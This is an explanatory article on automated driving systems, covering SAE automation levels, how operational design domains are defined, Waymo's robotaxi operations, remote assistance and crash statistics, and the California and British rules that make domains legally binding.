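# Automated driving systems as narrow autonomous agents bounded by operational design domains

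## What an operational design domain is

An automated driving system is hardware and software that together can perform the whole task of driving a road vehicle on a sustained basis. Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver, use these systems, as do a few private cars on motorways. Developers build each system only for particular streets, speeds, weather and traffic. This set of conditions is called its operational design domain (ODD), or domain. When conditions fall outside the domain, a person has to take over or the vehicle has to stop.

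Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers that writes vehicle standards. J3016 is voluntary and contains definitions, not safety requirements. An operational design domain becomes legally binding only where a regulator writes it into a permit or rule.

### Who drives, and who takes over

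SAE International bases its scheme on the dynamic driving task, which is everything required in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. The task includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, classifying what is on it and responding to it, planning manoeuvres such as a lane change, and signalling to others with lights or horn. It excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel. In a robotaxi, the passenger makes one of these decisions by typing in an address, and the system performs the driving task.

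J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish them by who drives and who takes over when the driving fails.

| Level | Who drives while the feature is on | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human | The human |
| 1 | The human, while the system controls steering or speed | The human |
| 2 | The human, while the system controls steering and speed | The human, who must supervise at all times |
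| 3 | The system, within its domain | The human, after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | The system, within its domain | The system |
| 5 | The system, wherever a human could drive | The system |

SAE's levels describe the roles that designers intended for the human and the system, not how well the system drives. A Level 2 system may steer and brake for an hour without a mistake, but the human is still the driver because the human does part of the watching and responding. Someone who stops watching the road at Level 2 is neglecting that role but is still the driver under SAE's definitions. Carmakers commonly call Level 2 systems driver assistance, though SAE's table uses that name for Level 1. A level applies to whichever feature is on, not to the car, so one car can offer Level 2 on a country road and Level 3 in a motorway jam.

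The newest edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), came out in September with plainer labels. Level 4, for instance, is now labelled automated driving "under defined conditions, with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". SAE warns that these labels are not the definitions of the levels.

Taking over when a failure prevents the system from driving reliably, or when the vehicle exits the domain, is called the fallback. At Level 3, the system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person in the driver's seat resumes control. That person need not watch the road beforehand but must be receptive to the request, as someone can hear a telephone ring without listening for it. Some Level 3 systems can pull over on their own when a clear shoulder is available. They are still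 Level 3 because a Level 4 system must be capable of performing the fallback every time, without relying on a human.

Level 3 has proved hard to sell. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) explains that the manufacturer bears liability while the system drives, and manufacturers have limited the domains to good weather, approved German motorways and, until recently, speeds of no more than 60 km/h. BMW is dropping its Level 3 feature from the 7 Series this year. Robotaxis are Level 4. No system had reached Level 5 by early 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

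If nobody resumes driving, the fallback aims to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition does not specify where the car must stop. It can pull onto a freeway shoulder, or stop in its current lane if the failure leaves no better option. The system may drive outside its domain for a while before stopping, because a car that meets unsuitable conditions often has to drive through some of them to reach a safe place to stop.

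Some difficulties don't require a fallback. In remote assistance, a remote person gives a driverless vehicle information or advice, and the system keeps driving. In SAE's example, a car stops for an object in its lane, and the assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. If the person steered or braked in real time, SAE would call it remote driving, which does not count as automation.

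### What goes into a domain

SAE J3016 defines an operational design domain as the operating conditions in which a system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle designed to operate only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

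A developer who wants to write such a thing down needs a list of headings. The British Standards Institution supplied one in a specification called PAS 1883, to which its vocabulary entry, BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), refers readers for detail. The international standard ISO 34503, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), uses the same taxonomy and adds rules for the format of a definition. It has three groups of attributes at the top:

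- Scenery covers whatever stays in one place: zones, the drivable area with its lanes, edges and surface, junctions, bridges and tunnels, temporary structures such as road works. A traffic light belongs here although it changes colour, and so does a drawbridge, because their location is fixed.
- Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles and light. ISO also places data connectivity in this group.
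- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

Under each heading, the definition of an operational design domain can use a general term or give a specific number. Under ISO's rules, a general term includes everything listed beneath it, so a definition that includes "rain" includes every kind of rain. A system that can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour, therefore needs a definition that states that limit. Attributes can also depend on one another. ISO gives the example of a vehicle with a top speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain.

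### A domain for an imaginary robotaxi

Suppose a company plans a robotaxi service in the middle of a city. A short domain might permit the following.

- Area: one mapped district, except the ambulance entrance of its hospital.
- Roads: distributor roads, local roads and parking spaces.
- Speed: up to 70 km/h in dry weather, up to 40 km/h in rain.
- Rain: up to 7.6 mm an hour, and heavier rain for no more than two minutes.
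- Fog: visibility of at least 244 metres.
- Snow and ice: none.
- Light: day and night.
- Road users: motor vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.

The rain and fog limits follow bands in *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020), guidance from an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium. The guidance's "moderate rain" band ends at 7.6 mm an hour. The two-minute allowance adapts an example from ISO.

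Consider four situations.

At 11 p.m., the taxi follows a cyclist down a local street at 35 km/h, in rain of 5 mm an hour. The driving may be unpleasant, but it is inside the domain because the list permits every element of it.

On a clear afternoon, police divert all traffic onto a motorway slip road that runs through the district. The slip road is outside the car's operational design domain because the domain doesn't include that type of road, even though the car might manage it perfectly well.

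If a taxi's operational design domain allows rain of 10 mm an hour for only two minutes, the taxi is outside its domain once the rain lasts longer, even if nothing on the street has changed. ISO says the system should predict such a boundary early enough to act before crossing it.

Smoke from a burning warehouse cuts visibility to 100 metres. The taxi's domain has a limit for fog but none for smoke, so it is unclear whether the taxi is still inside its domain. Setting a minimum visibility whatever the cause would close this gap, but others would remain. ASAM, an association of carmakers and toolmakers that is developing a machine-readable format for domains, accepts that no list of attributes can be exhaustive. It still requires each description to draw a yes-or-no boundary across all the attributes in the list it uses. The status of an attribute missing from the list remains undetermined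 unless the author also states a default. If missing attributes count as excluded, smoke is outside the domain, but so is every other unlisted condition, and the taxi will stop often. If they count as permitted, the company has promised to handle conditions that nobody thought of testing. For places, ISO has chosen the permissive default, so everything in a named zone belongs to the domain unless the author excludes it.

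Even where the list is clear, the car may also be unable to work out the answer. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium points out that a developer who writes "moderate rain" has not promised to measure rainfall. The phrase stands for how much the rain obstructs the sensors, and it gives the public a rough idea of when to expect a ride. So the taxi in the cloudburst might keep driving into the third minute because its cameras still deliver a usable picture.

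SAE and ASAM tend to differ on when a vehicle has left its operational design domain. In a note to its definition, SAE says that brief changes, such as a stretch of faded lane lines, are not necessarily exits, since the system determines when a change requires a fallback. ASAM separates the designed domain from the real world and holds that a vehicle has exited as soon as real conditions fall outside the design. ASAM's usage is more useful for studying accidents, because the cases that matter most are those in which the system never detects the change, and on SAE's reading such a system might never count as having left.

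### Designed, permitted and real limits

People use "the domain" loosely for three different sets of conditions. The company's engineers choose the conditions for which they design the taxi. A regulator may then allow it to operate in only some of them, for example by barring it from the streets around a stadium on match days. The third set is the conditions in which the taxi actually drives well, which people can discover only through testing and experience.

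The domain a system is designed for may not match the conditions it can handle. The imaginary taxi might drive well on the slip road, which is outside its designed domain. It is more dangerous for the domain to include conditions the car cannot handle. In *Defining the operating environment*, Richard Hawkins of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme identifies two sources of a vehicle's limits. Its sensors and software may fail to interpret the scene correctly, as when cameras face low, bright sun, or the vehicle itself may be unable to act reliably, as when ice lengthens its stopping distance. The taxi's list excludes ice but permits every hour of the day, so its designed domain includes low sun. If its cameras work poorly in glare, the company has claimed more than the car can do.

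According to Hawkins, a developer must demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If the developer cannot demonstrate enough safety, Hawkins proposes restricting the domain further.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium argues that the operational design domain is part of a product's design, that regulators can add particular limits but not specify the whole domain, and that no third party can discover a complete domain by testing. Manufacturers have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is right about the designed domain, because a test of how a car behaves does not show what conditions its engineers designed it for. The argument does not rule out outside tests of how well the car drives in the conditions its maker has claimed.

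### Conditions and behaviour

A domain limits the conditions in which a system may drive, while a behaviour specification sets out what the system should do in them. ASAM illustrates the difference with a road that has a T-junction and passenger cars, which is part of a domain. Adding what each car does at the junction turns it into a scenario, and a tester can then check whether the automated car responded as it should. The imaginary taxi's list permits cyclists but does not specify how much room to leave when passing one.

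The line between a vehicle's domain and its behaviour is not perfectly clean. A speed cap that drops in the rain looks very much like an instruction, yet ISO includes the vehicle's own speed in the domain. One proposal that Hawkins reviews, by Philip Koopman and a colleague, would also add traffic laws and social norms to the description. The distinction still matters for diagnosing failures. If a taxi hits a cyclist on a dry, mapped street at noon, its behaviour was wrong. If it keeps driving in rain too heavy for its domain, it has missed a limit. A developer can sometimes turn a problem of behaviour into a limit by excluding the condition that causes it, such as snow. This works only for conditions that the car can detect and avoid, which would hardly include cyclists in a city.

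### Narrowness, capability and agency

A system with a restricted domain can still be capable and agentic, because narrowness, capability and agency are independent properties. Narrowness describes how limited a system's range of tasks and conditions is, capability how well it performs within that range, and agency how far it selects and carries out its own steps towards a goal. A pocket calculator is narrow and very capable but has no agency. A cheap robot vacuum cleaner is narrow and somewhat agentic but not very capable. A software assistant that writes code, books travel and sends e-mail for its user is agentic but not narrow, and it is unclear what a domain for one would list. A robotaxi is narrow, capable and agentic. It only drives, and only within its domain, where it can handle the whole driving task without a human driver. Someone else chooses the destination, but the robotaxi plans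 and executes each manoeuvre of the trip without anyone's approval.

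## Waymo's robotaxis: driving without a human inside a fixed domain

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs the leading robotaxi service in the United States. In February 2026 Waymo had about 3,000 Level 4 cars, which drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

### From request to drop-off

Suppose a passenger in Torrance, near Los Angeles, uses the Waymo app to request a ride to a hotel downtown. The first limit is the service area, a boundary on a map. Torrance is a recent addition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, so a few months earlier her address would have been outside. Waymo can check this limit from the address alone, before it sends a car.

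The next limit is which roads the car can use. A route planner can keep a car in its domain by searching only roads the company has opened to it. Waymo can close a whole type of road at once, as it did with freeways in November 2026 after California banned it from them. This passenger will therefore travel downtown on surface streets. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. A map can record where the lanes are, but it cannot show that a road crew closed one this morning.

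Once moving, the car gets most of its information from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes beside it may be clear, so a system that checked only for free space would drive past. Waymo's software includes a model that can recognise the fire from camera images and prompt the car to turn round or take another route. A separate layer of onboard software then checks the path before the car follows it, but the model cannot prompt the car to reroute if it does not recognise the fire.

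Engineers can set weather limits in advance, such as how much rain is too much, but the car still has to judge the conditions it is in. Waymo has mostly avoided snow by operating where little of it falls. Waymo says the cities in its safety data have no appreciable snowfall, so the cars there rarely need to judge whether there is too much snow to drive. That approach will not work in Denver, where Waymo was preparing to start driverless operation in July 2026.

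The system also has to detect its own faults, since there may be nobody on board to notice a failing sensor. Waymo fits redundant computers, sensors and software so that one failure won't necessarily disable the car. Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara (2026), wrote in a letter to Senator Edward Markey that the car is designed to pull over after a collision, whether or not staff have confirmed it, and after losing its stable connection to staff. If it loses the connection, it keeps driving until it finds a suitable place to stop.

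People set the service area, the permitted types of road and the rules for a collision or a lost connection before the trip. Waymo can test these limits before the car leaves the depot. During the trip, the car has to perceive fires, closures, heavy rain and a safe place to stop. Limits that depend on perception can fail without warning, because a car that misreads the scene will carry on as if nothing had changed.

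### What remote staff do

A Waymo car contacts remote assistance when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help. According to McNamara, it sometimes does this even when it could confidently proceed. For the simplest requests, staff check whether someone is still in the car or whether the car is clean. For harder ones, they suggest a path around an obstacle.

After answering a car's request, a staff member returns to a pool to wait for the next one, which may come from any car. Staff do not watch particular cars and cannot steer, brake or accelerate them. The driving system can reject their advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers.

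Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped on a fast road in the lane next to the shoulder, specially trained staff can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the traffic. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

Other companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. Interiano (2026) told Markey in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can only advise, and that a truck whose request goes unanswered will make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla told him that its staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph.

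Waymo's staff work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, about half in each country. Those in the Philippines need a local driving licence and training in the road rules of the cities they serve. An Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions, police and towing.

A signal takes a median of 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and the American centres, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. The whole exchange takes seconds, including the time a person needs to look and decide. That is far too slow to prevent a collision, so the car has to avoid collisions on its own.

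About 70 people are on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars, which is too few to be secretly driving the whole fleet. But the number of staff is weak evidence of how often the cars need help. At 400,000 rides a week, each person on duty covers about 34 rides an hour. If each request took 30 seconds to answer, which is an assumption, the staff could handle three or four requests on every ride.

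### Is "fully autonomous" a fair description?

Waymo calls its cars fully autonomous. It has a good case under SAE International's definitions, since the system handles both the driving and the fallback, and remote assistance does not count as driving. In 2025 Waymo had an outside company, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote assistance, and McNamara reports that the auditor confirmed the assistance followed the industry's best practice. Waymo says remote assistance has always been part of the system's design.

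Critics of the claim that Waymo's cars drive without a human assess the whole service, including its remote staff. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that what matters is whether the car and its human assistants are acceptably safe together. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies, and none would disclose how often people help their vehicles. Its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, concludes that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Waymo told Markey that the number of requests for help is not material to judging its system, that the rate per mile has fallen, and that the figures are trade secrets.

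The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also doubts that cars reliably reject bad advice. It cites federal investigators' finding that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. This is a serious counterexample because much of the companies' safety argument depends on the car's ability to refuse bad advice. The office's concern about signal delay is weaker. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

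"Fully autonomous" is a fair description of who drives, but it is misleading if it suggests that the service could run without people. A car that gets no answer from remote staff can stop safely and still be Level 4, but if hundreds stop at once, they block the streets. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent more requests than staff could promptly answer. Koopman's term "remote drivers" stretches the usual meaning, but he is right that the cars and remote staff should be judged together. Waymo's crash rates measure the two together, because the cars could call on remote staff, so the rates cannot show how much of the safety comes from the staff.

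### How the domain grew

Waymo extended its driverless service from Phoenix to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. By October 2023, its vehicles had driven 7.14 million rider-only miles, with no human driver in the vehicle, according to Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*. Waymo has published running totals since.

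| Up to the end of | Rider-only miles |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.14 million |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million |

The latest total is the sum of the miles driven in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It therefore appears to omit newer cities, such as Dallas and Houston, and to understate the whole fleet's mileage.

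Waymo added freeways to the domain in 2025. It suspended freeway service in May 2026 to look into safety around construction sites, and after California's ban in November it suspended freeway service in other states as well. Waymo has also started serving airports, and by June 2026 it had merged its service areas around San Francisco into one, according to Waymo (2026).

The number of cities Waymo serves depends on the date and on what is counted. In February 2026, Waymo reported paid rides in six cities. By 8 July, anyone could download the app and take a ride in more than ten cities, and Waymo was preparing to go driverless in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. In November, the Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo served San Diego and more than ten other major cities, with more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles. Waymo has announced plans for London, Munich and Singapore.

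Waymo launches in each new city in stages. The cars first drive themselves with a specialist on board who can take over. Next they drive without the specialist and carry only employees. Waymo then admits the public, often starting with people on a waiting list. In Dallas, it started with riders from its list in February 2026, carried nearly 150,000 of them, and opened the service to everyone on 4 August. It opened the Houston service to everyone on 20 August.

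A new type of road or vehicle needs its own testing, even in a city that Waymo already serves. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone, it did not yet take passengers on freeways, and it described driverless testing there as the final step before offering those routes. In July, Waymo was testing a new car, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board.

Waymo tests new software in a simulator before it reaches the road. The company says it puts a version into its cars only after confirming "the absence of unreasonable risk" through its safety framework. It sets out the argument and evidence in a document called a safety case. Waymo chooses the criteria itself, so meeting them shows that it followed its own process, but crash records are needed to show whether that process works.

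### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares its cars with a human benchmark, an estimate of how often ordinary drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas. The figures up to June 2026 count every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
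| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

In the last row, Waymo had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few Waymo crashes, luck could explain part of the gap but not most of it. A standard 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 crashes would be 85% below the human benchmark.

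The improvement varies by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. In front-to-rear crashes, it had 88 compared with 169. One likely reason is that a Waymo car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front more easily than it can prevent the driver behind from hitting it. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports a separate study of earlier crashes that is consistent with this explanation. It found that Waymo cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

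Researchers build the benchmark from police crash reports and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles on surface streets and then make several adjustments.

- **Location.** Crashes are more common in dense districts, where Waymo does much of its driving. The researchers therefore weight each part of a city by the number of miles that Waymo drives there.
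- **Unreported crashes.** Waymo must report any crash with an alleged injury, while human drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. The researchers raise the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. They make no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.
- **Vehicles per crash.** Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's figures count its own vehicles, so the benchmark has to count vehicles too. Counting crashes instead would make human drivers look about twice as safe in this example.

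The benchmark still does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo cars also travel empty between passengers, with no occupants to injure. Waymo concedes that this accounts for some of the reduction in injuries, but replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag opened fell by just as much. The comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, so it provides no evidence about the part of the domain that California closed in November.

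### Independent checks and criticism

The most substantial outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The study covered about 50 million Waymo miles and 222 billion human miles between 2021 and 2024, according to CBT News' *Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds*. Injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. IIHS has some connection to Waymo, which quotes the institute's chief research officer on its safety page under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

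The results varied by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* puts the difference in Austin at 4% and attributes it partly to the small sample. It also reports that the researchers started with 736 crashes, judged 22% of them likely to be police-reportable, and counted 64 in autonomous mode. With so few crashes split among four cities, chance could strongly affect the results for each city.

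In San Francisco, Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes, while IIHS found a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes, which may not involve injuries. Streetsblog USA suggests that the lower figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. Injury crashes are probably the better guide to harm, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on which crashes are counted.

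IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The institute also criticised the federal monitoring system as inadequate for overseeing automated vehicles as their numbers grow. In its reply, Waymo welcomed the study as confirmation of its earlier peer-reviewed work but did not address the criticism of federal monitoring. Waymo's own crash counts come from that system's reports. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, says in a comment published by Waymo that the consistency of the results across cities strengthens the conclusions.

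Another objection is that the average human driver is too low a bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and people who drive old cars. Waymo answers that it is measuring its effect on existing traffic, which includes such drivers. It also points to a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering more than 25 million miles. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injury than recent human-driven cars, so the age of other people's cars explains little of its advantage. The study does not isolate sober, attentive drivers, and Waymo says that nobody has reliable figures for how many miles they drive. Waymo's record therefore supports the claim that it is safer than the existing mix of drivers, but not the claim that it is safer than a careful driver.

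### How many miles would settle the death rate?

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so comparing death rates takes many more miles of driving than comparing injury rates. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, and about 40,000 people die on American roads each year, which is roughly one death for every 80 million miles.

Suppose that Waymo's true rate were the same. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare and independent events, the chance of driving *m* million miles without a death would be

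e^(−*m*/80).

To show with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower, this chance has to fall to 5%. Solving e^(−*m*/80) = 0.05 gives *m* = 80 × ln 20, or about 240, so Waymo would need about 240 million miles without a death.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, so a record with no deaths would be just enough for a statistically significant result. One death would raise the requirement to about 380 million miles, and two would raise it to about 504 million. Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, which it includes with serious injuries. When it had driven 220.6 million miles, Waymo explained that this was too few for a statistically significant result. By this calculation, even a record with no deaths would have fallen short at that point.

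The human rate here is approximate. It is a national average that includes rural roads and freeways, and Waymo advises against comparing its cars with national averages. It also counts people killed, while Waymo's method counts vehicles involved in crashes. If the rate on city streets were half the national rate, Waymo would need 480 million miles without a death. At about four million miles a week, it would reach that distance in the summer of 2027.

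## Permits that make the domain legally binding

In California, a robotaxi company must describe its operational design domain in a permit application to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Once the DMV has approved the application, the company needs further approval to extend the service to new areas or types of road, even though it can rewrite its own design document at any time.

The California DMV rewrote its rules in April 2026. The new rules are in two documents, both titled *Order to Adopt*. One covers testing and the other covers deployment, which means operation outside a testing programme.

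### From testing to deployment in California

The rules apply to the "manufacturer", which includes a company that fits its driving system to somebody else's car. Before using public roads, the manufacturer must test its cars in controlled conditions that imitate each intended domain as closely as practicable. It then applies for three permits in turn.

1. A drivered testing permit lets the cars onto public roads with a test driver in the driver's seat, ready to take over at any moment. The company must show that it could pay $5 million in damages, and it cannot charge passengers.
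2. A driverless testing permit removes the test driver. Rides must still be free.
3. A deployment permit allows commercial use. Testing permits last two years, but a deployment permit has no expiry date.

Paid robotaxi rides also need a permit from another state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission.

Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Waymo's robotaxi fleet covers 50,000 miles in about two hours. Human drivers would have about 0.19 injury crashes over that distance, at the benchmark rate of 3.77 per million miles. Even a car five times as dangerous would have a 39% chance of finishing without an injury crash. Testing over 50,000 miles can therefore expose gross faults, but it cannot show that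 a car is as safe as a human driver.

The California DMV therefore relies mostly on the manufacturer's safety case. The amended rules require the manufacturer to describe the safety case's argument and the evidence behind it. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the rules do not require all the evidence, which may be highly technical and voluminous. The department can consult outside experts. It also accepts that no single safety standard for automated driving exists, so each company chooses its standards and explains how it applied them.

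### What a company must disclose and certify

The application must identify the domain and any common conditions in which the cars cannot drive reliably, such as certain weather, traffic or types of road. The company must explain how the system recognises weather bad enough to require a stop, and what the car does once it is outside its domain. It must also tell local authorities which public roads the cars will use, on which days and at what times, but the DMV's rules give cities no veto.

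The company then certifies that its cars are "designed to be incapable of operating in the autonomous mode" outside the domain. A route planner can keep a car inside a boundary on a map, but a car that meets thick fog on a bridge has to keep driving until it can stop safely.

The California DMV allows for a car leaving its domain, since a company may describe a fallback in which the car continues to a safe stopping place. The certificate is compatible with this fallback only if it concerns how the company designed the cars and does not guarantee every trip. On that reading, a car leaving its domain does not by itself prove that the certificate was false.

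The 2026 amendments widened the certificate. California DMV's marked-up *Order to Adopt* shows that the old version covered only driving "in areas" outside the domain, which suggests a limit on geography. The new version omits those words, so it also covers limits such as weather and time of day. The amendments also replaced a list of examples that companies had to consider, including snow, fog, black ice and construction zones, with broader headings such as "roadway characteristics". A company whose cars cannot cope with construction zones must still disclose this.

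### How a domain grows

To extend its domain, a company has to apply to amend the permit. It needs approval to do any of the following:

- drive in a new area or on a new type of road;
- raise the top speed by more than 15 mph;
- remove a restricted condition, such as heavy rain;
- change the days or hours of operation;
- use another make or model of car, or another SAE level.

The application requires an updated safety case and, for robotaxis, at least 25,000 test miles throughout the intended domain. The company can't use the change in its service until the department approves it.

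The 15 mph allowance is generous. A company approved for 50 mph could raise its top speed to 65 mph without this application, and a car has 69% more kinetic energy at 65 mph than at 50 mph.

### How the state can shrink it

Under the old deployment rules, the DMV could suspend or revoke a permit, and it used its suspension power against Cruise in October 2023. The amendments add a smaller step, called an operational restriction. The DMV can now reduce the number of cars, shorten their hours, require a test driver on board, or remove an area, road type or weather condition from the domain.

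The department normally gives 30 days' written notice. It can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from freeways on this ground after the company's cars repeatedly entered construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

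A company under an immediate restriction has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force meanwhile. The department's director, or someone the director appoints from its staff, hears the case, so the department reviews its own decision. To have the restriction lifted, the company must satisfy the department that it has dealt with the problem.

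Emergency officials can also close part of the domain for a few hours. Under the amended rules, a fire officer can send the company a message that marks out an area around a fire, and within two minutes the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The California DMV described a stricter duty in its announcement, under which cars inside the area must leave and no others may enter. The regulation sets a deadline for sending the instruction but not for clearing the area. The department changed the regulation's wording to match state law after commenters objected that the draft went further.

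Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. The section that creates these notices sets no fine. They mainly give the DMV evidence for a restriction or suspension.

### The federal role: crashes, defects and recalls

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, does not approve a robotaxi's domain in advance. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. No federal standard sets how well an automated system must drive or where it may drive. A car without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from some equipment standards, and NHTSA can attach conditions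 to the exemption.

Most of NHTSA's work on robotaxis begins after they are on the road. Under an order first issued in 2021, companies must report crashes involving automated driving systems. The June 2025 version gives them five days to report the most serious ones.

California requires companies to send the DMV the full federal report on any crash in the state, by the federal deadline. If NHTSA rescinds its crash-reporting order, the DMV will continue to require reports on the June 2025 terms. The DMV can also ask for video and other sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, which companies must keep for three years.

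When crash reports or complaints suggest a pattern, NHTSA can investigate whether the vehicles have a safety defect. If they do, the manufacturer must recall them. Most manufacturers announce the recall before NHTSA orders one.

In law, a recall is a formal declaration that certain vehicles have a safety defect or fail a federal standard, together with a duty to notify owners and provide a free remedy. If the defect is in a robotaxi's software, the remedy is usually a wireless update, which doesn't require a trip to a workshop. The company often owns every affected car and can update the fleet in days, sometimes before it files the recall. Waymo's recall in June 2026 covered nearly 3,900 cars.

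Unlike a routine update, a software recall requires the company to describe the defect and its remedy in a public document, and NHTSA can investigate again if the problem returns. But NHTSA does not test the new software before the cars receive it, so a company can complete a recall by installing a remedy that does not work. CBS News reports that Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones again in November, after the company took corrective action for similar incidents in May.

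Recalls also affect state permits. A company that files a defect report with NHTSA must send it to the DMV the same day. The DMV can immediately suspend the affected cars while a recall of their driving system remains open. This power is probably of little use against a company that updates its whole fleet before filing.

### Britain: authorising a car and holding a company responsible

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the Secretary of State for Transport the power to authorise vehicles as self-driving. A vehicle must first pass the self-driving test, which requires that it can travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling it or watching the road in order to intervene. The government assesses this for particular locations and circumstances, the Act's equivalent of an operational design domain, and the authorisation specifies them.

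The Act leaves the details of "safely" to a statement of safety principles. Ministers must frame the principles so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and their use will improve road safety overall. Careful and competent drivers are a higher standard than the existing mix of drivers, so Waymo's published record, which uses that mix as its benchmark, would not settle whether its cars meet the standard.

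Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer. This company is responsible for ensuring the vehicle still passes the test after it goes on sale, including after software updates. It must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. If the vehicle has no human who could take over, a licensed operator must also oversee its journeys. The government can fine these companies, and it can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime for them to withhold safety information or give false information about safety.

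California's permit rules mainly control what a company may operate, while the British Act also determines who is responsible for bad driving. The Act protects the user-in-charge, a person in the driving seat who can take over, from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

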